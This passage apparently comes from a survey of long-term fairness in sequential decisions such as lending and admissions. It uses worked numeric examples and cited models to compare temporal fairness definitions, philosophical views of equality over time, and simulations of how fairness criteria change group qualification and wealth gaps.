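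Alamdari and colleagues' definitions of fairness differ in when these running totals are checked. Long-term fairness requires a check only at the end, which both plans pass. Periodic fairness requires checks at regular intervals, such as every month or quarter, and anytime fairness requires one after every decision. Bounded fairness requires a check whenever a specified event occurs, for instance after each million doses. The planner then has to combine the results into one score. For the plan that serves A first, the final gap is zero, the average of the four monthly gaps is 20,000 doses and the worst is 40,000. A planner who scores the plans by the final gap will be indifferent between them, while one who uses the average or worst gap will split the shipments.

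When fairness depends on running totals, the present situation is not enough to judge it. If two equally qualified people ask for one loan, the bank may need to know who got the last one to treat them fairly. Alamdari and colleagues call such fairness non-Markovian, because the next step of a Markov chain depends only on its present state. The bank can solve this by adding a memory to the description of the situation, as with the fading effect of past approvals in Eutopia. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough only if the measure of how well each party has done takes finitely many values and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute it from the history. Finite memory is therefore not enough for a count of loans that can grow without limit, though a program that runs for a limited time can simply store the count.

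In one experiment, a simulated bank chose one applicant at a time for 40 steps. It aimed to keep the numbers of loans to two groups as close as possible while earning a profit margin of at least 10 percent. The researchers compared several learning algorithms with different kinds of memory, and all of them reached the profit target. Their own algorithm, which stored the difference between the groups' totals, lent most evenly. After each real decision, it also worked out what the result would have been with a different history, so it learned from many histories at once. Comparing the numbers of loans makes sense only if the groups are about equally large and apply about equally often. Otherwise the bank would have to keep track of applications as well.

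### Two groups that take turns

Suppose an institution accepts everyone in A and nobody in B in odd-numbered rounds, and does the reverse in even-numbered rounds. The definitions give very different verdicts:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Parity in every round | Violated every time, by 100 percentage points |
| Parity in the last round | Violated, whichever round is last |
| Parity in the limit | No limit exists |
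| Equal long-run averages | Satisfied: each group has an acceptance rate of 50 percent |
| Equal discounted sums, γ = 0.9 | Violated: B gets 90 percent of what A gets |
| Equal running totals, checked every second round | Satisfied every time |
| Equal running totals, checked every round | Violated after every odd round, by one turn |

The turn passes back and forth between the groups, like the credit ratings in the earlier example where everybody switched every year. The stationary distribution gives each group half, which matches the long-run average but doesn't match any single round. Rateike and colleagues prevent such cycles by requiring that a person always has some chance of keeping the same score. Ghalme and colleagues also assume there are no cycles.

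Turn-taking can be a reasonable policy when there is only one loan, job or dose to give each round. Somebody has to go without, and alternating is as close to equality as possible. Alamdari and colleagues use strict turn-taking as the optimal solution in a simulation where a shop gives away one doughnut at a time.

Turn-taking can even be slightly more productive than equal treatment. If both groups in the two-group model have A's figures, they respond identically. Under turn-taking, the qualified share of each group eventually alternates between 70 and 75 percent, averaging 72.5. An equal lottery that accepts half of each group in every round leaves both at 71.4 percent. Turn-taking does better because only unqualified people benefit from acceptance in this model, and each group's turn comes when more of its members are unqualified. Requiring parity in every round would rule out turn-taking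 despite its higher average.

But a measure that uses only the size of the gap in each round can't distinguish turn-taking from permanent exclusion. If the institution accepted everyone in A and nobody in B every time, the gap would also be 100 points in every round, so any average, sum or maximum of those sizes would be the same for both policies. Most people would find permanent exclusion far worse, and that judgment depends on which group was ahead in earlier rounds.

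### Whole lives and single moments

Philosophers have argued about this problem since McKerlie (1989), in *Equality and time*, questioned the standard view that equality concerns people's lives as a whole. On that view, inequality at one time is acceptable if an opposite inequality makes up for it at another. Galanis and Veneziani (2017), in *Equality of when?*, set out the alternatives with lives of four equal stages and a number for how well someone does in each:

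| | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Constant equality | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Changing places | 10, 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 10 |
| Permanent inequality | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Everyone has a total of 20 in the first two rows, so on the whole-lives view the two rows are equally good in terms of equality. McKerlie objected that, on this view, a society could have extreme inequality at every moment and still count as equal, provided that people eventually swapped places. The alternative McKerlie describes, the simultaneous segments view, compares people who are alive at the same time and adds up the inequality at each time. It doesn't compensate for past inequality.

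On that view, changing places is bad, but the view has the same problem as the measures of gap size. The difference is 10 at every stage in both the second and third rows, so the two rows are equally bad on most simple measures. The philosopher Larry Temkin concluded that each view is plausible in some cases and implausible in others. Michael Huemer went further and argued that equality is not a coherent goal once lives are divided into stages.

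Others have responded by changing the goal. Kappel, in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, argues that such cases trouble people because somebody is badly off, rather than because two people differ. On this priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, reaches the related conclusion that priority is easier to defend than equality as a principle for people at particular times.

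Galanis and Veneziani think the critics confuse ranking unequal distributions with choosing a distribution to aim for. Even if no view ranks every unequal distribution correctly, a society can still have a clear target. They propose equality between corresponding stages of life, so that everyone has the same prospects in childhood, the same prospects in middle age and so on, whenever they were born. Changing places fails this test, but a society that gives more health care to the old than to the young can pass it, since everyone gets the larger share when they are old.

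Jecker (2023) points out that whether two people are equal at a time depends on how long a period one chooses, and that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The same is true of whether a round is fair. If the institution that takes turns reported its figures every two years instead of every year, they would show perfect parity. Anyone who requires fairness in every round therefore has to set the length of a round by how much a delay harms the people who wait. Waiting two weeks for a loan may do no harm, but waiting two years can mean losing a house or a business.

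### People who are there for only one round

The philosophers' examples follow the same people from stage to stage, but models of groups often don't. If a bank refuses a borrower this year and lends to the same borrower next year, the second decision can make up for the first. But a college usually decides about a person only once. If it admits only members of A this year and only members of B next year, the groups have equal averages over the two years, but this year's applicants from B get nothing because next year's places go to other members of B.

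On the whole-lives view, turn-taking can therefore be fair at the bank and unfair at the college, where two people born in the same year end up with unequal lives. Bidadanure, who writes on justice between generations, draws a similar distinction between age groups and birth cohorts. Everyone who lives long enough passes through each age, so unequal treatment by age can even out over a life. An inequality between birth cohorts stays with their members, because people can't change when they were born. Race and, for most people, sex are like birth cohorts in this respect.

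Some of the bank's borrowers may never get their turn, because they move away, give up or lose the business they wanted to finance. *Longevity and Age-Group Justice* (2023) makes a similar point about inequality between age groups. Supporters of the whole-lives view would otherwise expect such inequality to even out, but the paper argues that unequal lifespans give them a reason to object to it. In the lending case, suppose each borrower has a 90 percent chance of still being in the pool one round later. Under turn-taking, someone in A who joins in the first round can expect about 5.3 loans, and someone in B about 4.7. These are the discounted sums with γ = 0.9, so discounting can represent the chance that a person will not be there to benefit, as well as impatience. For applicants to a college who get only one chance, γ is zero, and only the first round counts.

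A slow approach to equality raises the same issue as turn-taking. A policy that closes the gap between two groups over thirty years satisfies the definitions of fairness based on the limit and the long-run average, but someone who applies in the second year experiences only the unequal period. The policy also violates equality between corresponding stages of life, because that person had worse prospects at eighteen than an equally placed applicant thirty years later. The later applicant's better prospects are a reason to adopt the policy, but they do not compensate the earlier applicant.

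Some philosophers value equality mainly because it lets people live together without domination or inferior status. On this view, a better relationship between the groups can benefit earlier applicants who live to see it, but it offers much less over longer periods. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns (2025), in *Do we have relational reasons to care about intergenerational equality?*, argue that such reasons for an equal distribution do not apply between generations that never overlap. An applicant whom the college turned away in the second year could still benefit from a second chance to apply or from compensation, if the college offered it while that person could still use it.

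## Whether fair decisions at every step lead to a fair population

Per-step fairness protects the applicants in each round, but many of its supporters also expect it to make groups more alike over time. Mouzannar and colleagues argue that equal treatment is rarely a goal in itself, and that people who favor affirmative action usually hope groups will stop differing in their qualifications. As an example of two groups becoming more alike, they cite bachelor's degrees among Americans aged 25 or older. In 1967, 13 percent of men and 8 percent of women had one, and by 2015, 32 percent of men and 33 percent of women did. One common explanation is Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education, together with the end of quotas that had limited women's admission. Much else changed in those years, so the figures can't show how much equal treatment contributed.

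### The argument for expecting equality

The hopeful view amounts to this argument:

1. In every round, the institution treats the groups equally, for instance by accepting the same share of each.
2. The groups respond to acceptance and rejection in the same way.
3. A score means the same in both groups. Qualified people in A and B have the same distribution of scores, and so do unqualified people.
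4. Therefore, any difference in qualification rates will fade.

The argument works in the two-group model if both groups respond as A does. Suppose the institution accepts half of each group by lottery. An unqualified person then becomes qualified with probability 0.25, and both groups follow the rule

next q = 0.25 + 0.65q

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

next gap = 0.65 × gap

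A gap of 30 percentage points between the two groups' qualification rates shrinks to 19.5 points after one round, 12.7 after two and 8.2 after three. Both rates approach 71.4 percent, wherever they started.

This result requires equal decisions. If the institution instead accepts 70 percent of A and 30 percent of B, the groups settle at 75.6 and 65.5 percent, even though they respond identically.

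### Groups that respond differently

In this case, group B again responds more weakly to acceptance than group A. The institution still accepts half of each group, and both groups start at 60 percent qualified.

| Round | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 64.0% | 60.0% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 66.6% | 60.0% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 68.3% | 60.0% | 8.3 |
| Eventually | 71.4% | 60.0% | 11.4 |

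When acceptance benefits people in group A more than people in group B, a gap opens between the groups even if they started out equal and every round of decisions satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity. This happens without anyone in B losing anything.

Accepting more people by lottery widens the gap further. If the institution accepts 10 percent of each group, the groups' qualification rates settle at 56.5 and 52.4 percent. If it accepts everyone, they settle at 80 and 66.7 percent. The gap grows from 4 points to 13, but both groups end up better qualified, so judging the policies by the gap alone would favor the one that is worse for both groups.

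The timing of an evaluation can also mislead. If A starts at 30 percent and B at 60, A rises to 44.5, 53.9 and then 60.1 percent over three rounds. An evaluator who measured the groups then would find them almost equal and might credit the equal lottery, but one round later A would be four points ahead.

A gap under equal treatment doesn't prove that the institution should have treated the groups differently, because the gap might have been wider if it had. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the equilibrium under each fairness criterion with the one under a myopic policy that has no fairness criterion. They first consider groups whose scores mean the same thing but whose transition probabilities differ. If the leg-up effect dominates, so that acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified later, both demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the gap or leave it unchanged. If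 lack of motivation dominates, both criteria widen the gap or leave it unchanged. In either case, the group that was behind stays behind or at best catches up.

A myopic bank sets a higher cut-off for the less qualified group because the same score is weaker evidence that someone in that group is qualified. Either fairness criterion makes the bank lower that cut-off and accept more of the group. Whether this helps or harms the group depends on whether acceptance helps its members or discourages them.

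A lottery can imitate the effect. Suppose an institution prefers group A and accepts 70 percent of A and 30 percent of group B, until a parity rule makes it accept half of each. The first column of results below uses the usual figures. In the second column, an unqualified person who loses the lottery becomes qualified with probability 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B. For an unqualified person who wins, the probabilities are 0.3 in A and 0.1 in B.

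| Acceptance rates | Qualified if acceptance helps | Qualified if acceptance discourages |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of A, 30% of B | 76% and 57% (gap 19) | 77% and 71% (gap 6) |
| 50% of each | 71% and 60% (gap 11) | 78% and 67% (gap 11) |

The same policy change reduces the gap by 8 points in one case and increases it by 5 in the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that where acceptance discourages people, institutions should combine fairness criteria with support that helps accepted people become or stay qualified. The credit builder trial in St. Louis found opposite effects among members of the same credit union, so it may be hard to know in advance which case applies to a whole group.

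### Scores that mean different things

Unlike a lottery, a bank or college relies on scores. Zhang and colleagues also study a case where both groups respond alike, with the leg-up effect dominant, but their scores differ. Qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, while unqualified people in B tend to score lower than unqualified people in A. A college entrance test that is biased against one group could produce this difference.

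Suppose acceptance helps unqualified people in both groups as much as it helps those in A in the two-group model, and a college uses one cut-off for everyone. In each group, 80 percent of qualified applicants pass, so equal opportunity holds in every round. However, 30 percent of unqualified applicants in A also pass, compared with only 10 percent in B. Group A settles at 65.5 percent qualified and group B at 56.5 percent, because the test identifies unqualified people more accurately in B, which gives fewer of them the chance to improve.

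Zhang and colleagues prove that in such cases, A ends up ahead under the myopic policy with no fairness criterion if the institution gains enough from a qualified applicant relative to what it loses from an unqualified one. Equal opportunity always narrows that gap without putting B ahead. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or put B ahead, depending on the numbers. In the example, the college accepts about 63 percent of A and 50 percent of B once the groups have settled. To equalize these rates, it would have to lower B's cut-off relative to A's, which would give more of B's unqualified members a chance to improve.

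Fairness criteria can even make groups unequal when they would have become equal without them. Zhang and colleagues show that, for any score distributions, there are transition probabilities under which a myopic policy with no fairness criterion brings both groups to the same qualification rate. Adding either demographic parity or equal opportunity makes the rates unequal if the groups' score distributions differ, but leaves them equal if the distributions are the same.

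To see how this can happen, suppose both groups are 60 percent qualified and a bank accepts these shares of them:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 85% | 75% |
| Unqualified people accepted | 20% | 10% |
| Gain in an unqualified person's chance from acceptance | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The bank accepts half as many unqualified people in B as in A, but acceptance helps them twice as much. Unqualified people in both groups therefore become qualified at an average rate of 0.15, which keeps 60 percent of each group qualified. An equal opportunity rule then requires the bank to accept 80 percent of qualified people in each group, so the bank raises A's cut-off and lowers B's. If it then accepts 17 percent of unqualified people in A and 16 percent in B, and keeps to those rates, the qualified share falls to 58.8 percent in A and rises to 64.3 percent in B.

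Such an exact balance would be a coincidence, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that inequality is the more common result without a criterion. Their proof shows that equal treatment can cause inequality, but gives no reason to think this happens often.

They also simulated lending to white and Black Americans, starting from real credit scores and assuming that the leg-up effect dominated. When both groups had the same transition probabilities, demographic parity generally equalized their repayment rates. Equal opportunity did so only if people who could repay were likely to remain able to after a refusal. If they often lost that ability after a refusal, equal opportunity made the inequality worse as acceptance became more helpful to people who could not yet repay. The inequality was greater when the Black group had less favorable transition probabilities.

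A score can also mean something different because the bank underestimates one group. Liu and colleagues find that a profit-maximizing bank then lends that group too little, and that a rule that increases lending to it has more room to help. The case for a fairness criterion is therefore sometimes stronger when the premise about scores fails.

### Groups that respond alike but settle apart

Fair decisions at every step may not lead to a fair population, even if groups respond identically and the institution has perfect information about qualifications, because groups that start at different levels of qualification may settle at different levels. Mouzannar and colleagues study an institution that can see exactly who is qualified. With no fairness criterion, it accepts all the qualified people and nobody else. It can satisfy demographic parity by refusing qualified people from the better qualified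 group (under-acceptance) or by accepting unqualified people from the other group (over-acceptance).

An institution that maximizes its gain each round chooses between them by a simple calculation. Raising the common acceptance rate adds qualified people from A and unqualified people from B, so it pays if

A's share of the population × gain per qualified person > B's share × loss per unqualified person

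A bank that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default will choose over-acceptance only if A makes up more than 80 percent of the population.

That choice can determine both groups' long-term qualification rates. Suppose a higher acceptance rate for a group encourages its members to become qualified. If institutions accept more than half of a group, its qualification rate moves halfway toward 80 percent by the next round. Otherwise, it moves halfway toward 20 percent. Group A starts with 60 percent of its members qualified, and group B with 40 percent.

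| | No criterion | Parity by under-acceptance | Parity by over-acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% | 60% and 40% |
| Round 1 | 70% and 30% | 40% and 30% | 70% and 60% |
| Round 2 | 75% and 25% | 30% and 25% | 75% and 70% |
| Eventually | 80% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 80% and 80% |

Without a fairness criterion, a 20-point gap between the two groups grows to 60 points, even though both groups follow the same rule. Parity closes the gap either way, but under-acceptance closes it by lowering group A to group B's level.

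Mouzannar and colleagues prove a more general version of this contrast for groups that could settle at several levels. They assume that a qualified person is always at least as likely to be qualified in the next round as an unqualified one. Under-acceptance then leads to equality from almost any starting point, but the population's long-run value to the institution is at most what it would have been without parity. Over-acceptance may not produce equality, but if it does, that value is at least what it would have been without parity.

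Over-acceptance works in the table because accepting anyone, qualified or not, encourages the group. Critics of affirmative action often dispute this. According to the "mismatch" hypothesis, selecting people who are not yet qualified can reduce the number who become qualified later. Mouzannar and colleagues conclude that either side may be right, depending on how people respond.

Parity can also help when the groups would have become equal anyway. Mouzannar and colleagues show that if the groups were converging slowly and over-acceptance speeds this up enough, the institution gains more in total than it would have with no criterion. It loses on the unqualified people it accepts at first, but B's members become qualified sooner. Under-acceptance preserves the eventual equality, but the institution gains no more in any round than it would have with no criterion, and may gain less.

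### Loans that lower scores

In lending, getting a loan can harm people more directly, because they may default. Liu and colleagues describe the effect on a group with an *outcome curve*, which plots the average change in the group's score against the share of the group that gets a loan. The bank lends to the highest scorers first, so raising the acceptance rate adds borrowers who are less likely to repay. The curve rises as long as the added borrowers gain on average, then falls.

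A hypothetical group B has five equal parts, whose members have a 90, 70, 50, 40 and 30 percent chance of repaying, respectively. As before, repaying raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150.

| Acceptance rate in B | Chance of repaying in the last fifth accepted | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 |
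| 80% | 40% | −7.5 |
| 100% | 30% | −24.0 |

Liu and colleagues call a positive change improvement, a change of zero stagnation and a negative change decline. Here, stagnation occurs at acceptance rates of zero and 67.5 percent. They say a group suffers relative harm when it does worse than it would have under a bank that only maximized profit. Such a bank, if it needed a four-fifths chance of repayment to break even, would lend to the first fifth of B and raise B's average by 10.5 points. An acceptance rate of 60 percent would also raise B's average, but by less, so it would cause relative harm.

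Under demographic parity, B's position on this curve depends partly on the size of the other group, A. Suppose 80 percent of A's members have a 90 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 30 percent chance. Without a criterion, the bank lends to 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B. Under parity, it must lend to the same percentage of each group, so it weighs the profit from more loans to A against the losses on more loans to B. If A makes up between 50 and 75 percent of the population, the most profitable common rate is 40 percent, and B gains slightly more than without parity. If A's share is between 75 and 80 percent, the common rate is 60 percent and B suffers relative harm. If A's share is above 80 percent, the bank lends to 80 percent of both groups, and B's average score falls. Small minorities are most at risk because losses on loans to them have little effect on the bank's total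 profit.

A bank that only maximizes profit can't cause decline in this model, because Liu and colleagues assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's score on average. This is reasonable when a default costs the bank the whole loan and repayment earns it only the interest. The assumption would fail for a lender that broke even at a 50 percent chance of repayment, because borrowers need a chance of two thirds to benefit on average. Jabbari and Wang call borrowers between those two figures "extractive candidates", because the lender profits from loans that make them worse off on average.

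Equal opportunity can also lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. It often makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than parity would, which protects the group from overlending but sometimes leaves it with fewer loans than it would get with no fairness criterion. Suppose the disadvantaged group, B, has a few applicants with excellent scores and many with poor ones. A profit-maximizing bank might accept 95 percent of the people in B who would repay, but only 85 percent of those in A, because A's creditworthy members are spread over a wider range of scores. Equal opportunity would require the bank to equalize these rates, and B would lose loans.

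Liu and colleagues tested the model on American credit scores, with a population that was 18 percent Black and 82 percent white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led it to lend so much to the Black group that the group's average score fell. Equal opportunity and profit maximization both raised the average, by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered the average. The bank was then so cautious that it refused many people who would have benefited from loans, and a fairness criterion could lead it to approve some of them. The experiment shows that the theoretical results can occur with realistic score distributions, but it doesn't measure the effect of any real fairness rule, because the score changes were assumed.

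### What happens after many rounds

Results from a single round might be too pessimistic if groups recover later, so D'Amour and colleagues simulated the lending problem for 100 rounds, as Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. They compared a profit-maximizing bank with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity in each round. The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. More of that group's borrowers defaulted, and the gap in credit scores was wider in the end than under the profit-maximizing bank.

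The disadvantaged group also received many more loans from the equal opportunity bank. Srinivasan points out that the policy therefore looks harmful if judged by credit scores and beneficial if judged by access to credit. For a borrower who used the money to keep a business open, the loan may have been worth a lower score. The simulation doesn't measure what people did with their loans, so it can't determine whether the policy helped or harmed them overall.

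*FairSense* (2025) used the same credit data and varied the settings of such a simulation to find which mattered most for long-term fairness. Profit maximization reduced long-term unfairness more than equal opportunity did, though the size of the bank's gains and losses also mattered. This supports the earlier result but isn't independent evidence, because both simulations build on Liu and colleagues' model of lending.

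Results are more favorable when the fairness goal is to raise the worse-off group's acceptance rate without lowering anyone else's. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues compare policies that give different weights to fairness and to the lender's losses. More fairness always increases the lender's losses before the population responds, but afterward a fairer policy can be better for both sides.

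The first few extra loans cost the lender nearly nothing. In the running example, the bank expects to break even on an applicant with an 80 percent chance of repaying, and to lose only slightly on one just below that. Yet a loan raises such an applicant's score by about 30 points on average, so the bank can expect a better customer next time. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if disadvantaged applicants are less costly to the lender after a break-even loan than after a refusal, every policy that puts too little weight on fairness is worse for at least one side and better for neither. In their test on American credit scores, policies with a small weight on fairness were worse in this way.

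That result depends on the lender counting its actual gains and losses on loans. If it counts mistaken decisions instead, its figures may improve because applicants have become less qualified, since refusing someone who is now unlikely to repay no longer counts as a mistake. That improvement would not be evidence that anyone in the population had benefited.

### Equal decisions among fewer applicants

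All these models require equal treatment across the whole group, while Eutopia requires it only among the people who apply. Palit and colleagues simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth and other characteristics based on American income data. The lender first learned a policy and then used it for 3,000 episodes of 200 decision rounds each. One version of the lender maximized profit alone. Another was also penalized for violating equal opportunity between men and women. A third was penalized for any difference in average wealth, and the weight of that penalty rose while the difference persisted and fell once it closed.

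These are the averages over ten runs for lenders that took account of how their decisions would affect future applications:

| Lender's aim | Final wealth gap | Men's growth in wealth, as a multiple of women's | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 4.67 | 7.50 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 1,087 | 3.98 | 7.44 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 46.5 | 1.05 | 4.91 |

Equal opportunity made little difference to the wealth gap or the profit. The gap was 94 lower than under profit maximization, but its standard deviation across the ten runs was 332, so this improvement may be due to chance. Penalizing the wealth gap almost closed it but reduced profit by about a third.

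The equal opportunity lender met its criterion early, when the difference in approval rates fell to about one percentage point. The penalty then stopped affecting its decisions, so the lender went back to maximizing profit. Because wealthier groups apply more often in Eutopia, the men's initial lead kept growing. They eventually filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person.

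Suppose a lender approves half of all creditworthy applicants. If 1,000 creditworthy men and 1,000 creditworthy women apply, each group gets 500 loans. If only 250 of the women still apply, they get 125 loans and the men still get 500. Equal opportunity holds exactly in both cases. In the simulation, the share of women who received a loan during an episode peaked at 5 to 7 percent and then fell to 1.8 percent, while the men's share kept rising. A penalty on the wealth gap can't become ineffective in this way, because the gap starts to widen again as soon as the lender ignores it.

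An even clearer example comes from lenders that had not learned to anticipate applicants' responses, most of which ended up approving nearly everyone who applied. This treats men and women alike by any standard, yet the wealth gap under these lenders was more than 3,000, and men's wealth grew about ten times as fast as women's. The gap came from differences in how often men and women applied, which approving everyone did not change.

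Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term fairness requires a lender to aim for equal outcomes, but their other results complicate this. When the lender tried to raise the lower of the two groups' approval rates among creditworthy applicants, instead of penalizing the difference between the rates, the final wealth gap averaged only 208. However, the results varied too much between runs to call this version reliable, with a standard deviation of 1,329, and about a quarter of the men and a sixth of the women never received a loan. Trying to raise the poorer group's average wealth also failed to keep the groups close. It ended with a gap of 3,082, this time with women's wealth growing about ten times as fast as men's. Only the lender that penalized the wealth gap itself kept the groups close together.

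In Eutopia, the profit-maximizing lender also did lasting harm, whereas in D'Amour and colleagues' simulation it did less harm than the equal opportunity lender. The difference is probably due to how each simulation treats defaults. In D'Amour and colleagues' model, a default lowers the borrower's score, so a lender that avoids risky loans also protects people from harm. In Eutopia, a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, and people fall behind when they don't get loans. A selective lender therefore protects nobody there, whether it selects for profit alone or also satisfies equal opportunity. Because each simulation leaves out the kind of harm that the other includes, neither shows whether profit-maximizing lenders are harmful in general.

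A shrinking pool of applicants can also make a lender with no fairness criterion look fair. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulated applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how the lender treats their peers. Without fairness constraints, the lender's figures seemed to improve because disadvantaged applicants had left. To detect this, an auditor would need to know how many people in each group had stopped applying and how the lender treated those who remained.

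The results of both simulations depend on assumptions about how people respond. In Eutopia, men would pull ahead more slowly if applications depended less on wealth. Palit and colleagues also kept each person's chance of default fixed in these experiments, so a woman who became wealthier through loans was no more likely to repay the next one. If wealth made repayment easier, lending to women early on could make them more profitable customers later, so a lender that looked far enough ahead might have had its own reason to keep them applying.

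## What it means to keep a fair state

Fair decisions can still leave a population unequal, so some researchers target the state of the population itself. Rateike and colleagues want that state to become fair in the long run and then stay fair. They begin with the second requirement by imagining a society where credit scores are already fairly distributed and asking what a bank's policy must do to keep them that way.

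### The argument for a stationary state

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. In the current round, each group has a fair distribution of scores, μ.
2. The policymaker wants the next round to be fair as well.
3. Under the bank's policy, a group's distribution in the next round is μP, where P is its table of transition probabilities.
4. Therefore each group must satisfy μ = μP.

The bank knows the distribution it wants to keep and has to find a policy whose transition probabilities leave that distribution unchanged. This reverses the earlier example with good and poor credit, where the transition probabilities were known and the task was to find the stationary distribution. Rateike and colleagues call this "the fundamental problem of finding long-term fair policies" and add that any policy aiming at a fair stationary state must eventually solve the equation. A bank may change its policy many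 times before then, but once the population reaches the fair state, the policy in force has to keep it there.

With two score levels, keeping a fair state requires as many people to move up as move down in each group. If a fifth of the high scorers drop every year whatever the bank does, as in the credit example, then keeping 60 percent of each group at the high score requires 30 percent of its low scorers to move up each year.

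Suppose low scorers move up if they get a loan and repay it, and otherwise stay low. If 75 percent of low scorers in group A and 50 percent in group B would repay, the bank has to lend to 40 percent of A's low scorers and 60 percent of B's. This moves up 30 percent of low scorers in each group, so both groups stay at 60 percent. With more score levels, the same balance has to hold at each level.

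Some distributions look fair, but no policy can maintain them. If 75 percent of each group had high scores, 15 percent of the group would drop to low scores every year, and 60 percent of the low scorers would have to move up to replace them. In A, the bank could achieve this by lending to 80 percent of low scorers. In B, even lending to all low scorers would move only half of them up, so B's share of high scorers would fall under any policy, to 71 percent at best.

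### Staying equal without staying the same

The argument goes wrong between its second and fourth steps. The policymaker wants the next state to be fair, but the equation requires it to be the same as the present one. These requirements are equivalent if only one distribution counts as fair, for instance if the policymaker wants exactly 60 percent of each group to have high scores. But if "fair" means that the groups are equal, the next state can be fair without being the same as the present one, because two groups can be equal at many levels.

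Rateike and colleagues make this slip themselves in a 2023 workshop version of their paper. There a bank wants the two groups to have equal distributions of credit scores, whatever those distributions are. Once the groups are equal, however, the bank is supposed to keep the distribution unchanged. For equality it would be enough that equal groups stay equal:

if μ_A = μ_B, then μ_A·P_A = μ_B·P_B

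The two-group model shows the difference. Suppose the institution accepts 25 percent of group A and 75 percent of group B by lottery. An unqualified person's chance of being qualified in the next round is then

in A: 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.175

in B: 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.175

Qualified people stay qualified with probability 0.9 in both groups, so both follow the same rule, next q = 0.175 + 0.725q, where q is the fraction of the group that is qualified. If each group starts at 50 percent qualified, both move to 53.75 percent, then to 56.5 and 58.4, and eventually approach 63.6 percent. The groups are equal in every round, although neither group's distribution is stationary before it reaches that limit.

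The equation still matters here because 63.6 percent is a stationary state. If a fixed policy brings each group to a limit, groups that stay equal forever must have the same limit, and that limit is stationary. Such a policy therefore can't keep the groups equal forever unless an equal stationary state exists, even if the population never quite reaches it.

A policy that keeps changing can keep a fair state even if the population never settles. Suppose a lender has money to lend only every second year. In good years it accepts a third of group A and everyone in group B, and in bad years it accepts nobody. Acceptance adds 0.1 to an unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified in both groups in good years and nothing in bad ones, so groups that start out equal remain equal. Eventually, both groups are 61.4 percent qualified after each good year and 59.1 percent after each bad one.

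Keeping one chosen distribution, or staying at equality under a fixed policy, therefore requires stationarity, but equality itself does not. Rateike and colleagues' method is less restrictive than their argument. An optimization program tries fixed policies, computes the stationary distribution each would produce, and checks whether it is fair. The program can so choose among many fair distributions, and in their main example it looks for the one that earns the bank the most.

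A fixed policy and a settled state still have advantages. Rateike and colleagues point out that when a bank keeps revising its policy, two people with the same features can get different decisions in different years, which may undermine trust. A settled state also rules out decline, which equality alone does not. If the institution in the two-group model stopped accepting anyone once both groups had reached 63.6 percent, both would fall back toward 50 percent together. Requiring stationarity would prevent this, but it would also prevent the rise from 50 to 63.6 percent, which most people would welcome. A minimum level for both groups would prevent the decline and still allow the improvement.

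### Equal groups and unequal acceptance rates

In the two-group model, keeping the groups equal takes permanently unequal acceptance rates. Acceptance raises an unqualified person's chance by 0.3 in A and by 0.1 in B, so the effects match only if

0.3 × (A's acceptance rate) = 0.1 × (B's acceptance rate)

B's acceptance rate must stay at three times A's, even after the groups have settled. The two groups can have both equal acceptance rates and equal qualification rates in every round only if nobody is accepted.

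This policy is hard to defend to an applicant from A. When both groups are 63.6 percent qualified, a qualified person in A has a 25 percent chance of acceptance and a qualified person in B has a 75 percent chance. The policy violates demographic parity and equal opportunity by 50 percentage points in every round. A's acceptance rate is a third of B's, far below the four fifths that American employment guidelines use as a warning sign. The groups' equal state would also be a weak legal defense if courts followed the reasoning in *Connecticut v. Teal* that the law protects individuals as well as groups.

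Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that policies that treat groups differently may be prohibited in some settings, such as criminal justice. They also warn that violating fairness in the short term can lead to costly lawsuits, citing the $2.8 million that the retailer Target agreed to pay in 2015 after a federal agency found discrimination.

A defender of the policy can answer that equal acceptance rates also lead to a permanent inequality. If the institution accepts half of each group, A settles at 71.4 percent qualified and B at 60 percent. Members of B are then less likely to be able to repay a loan or finish a degree, which could also hurt them at other institutions that select for the same qualifications. This reply is strongest where being qualified is valuable in itself, and weaker where people mainly want acceptance, as when a family needs a loan to buy a house. Rateike and colleagues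 note that equal credit scores or repayment rates do not guarantee equal access to credit, and in this case equal qualification rates require unequal access.

Another defense of the unequal rates is that they bring later benefits. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a system that deliberately shows users more content from a disadvantaged group, accepting somewhat worse results in the short term, so that engagement with the group grows and a lasting inequality does not develop. This is easier to accept if the extra exposure eventually becomes unnecessary. In the two-group model, the unequal rates always remain necessary because B's weaker response to acceptance is permanent.

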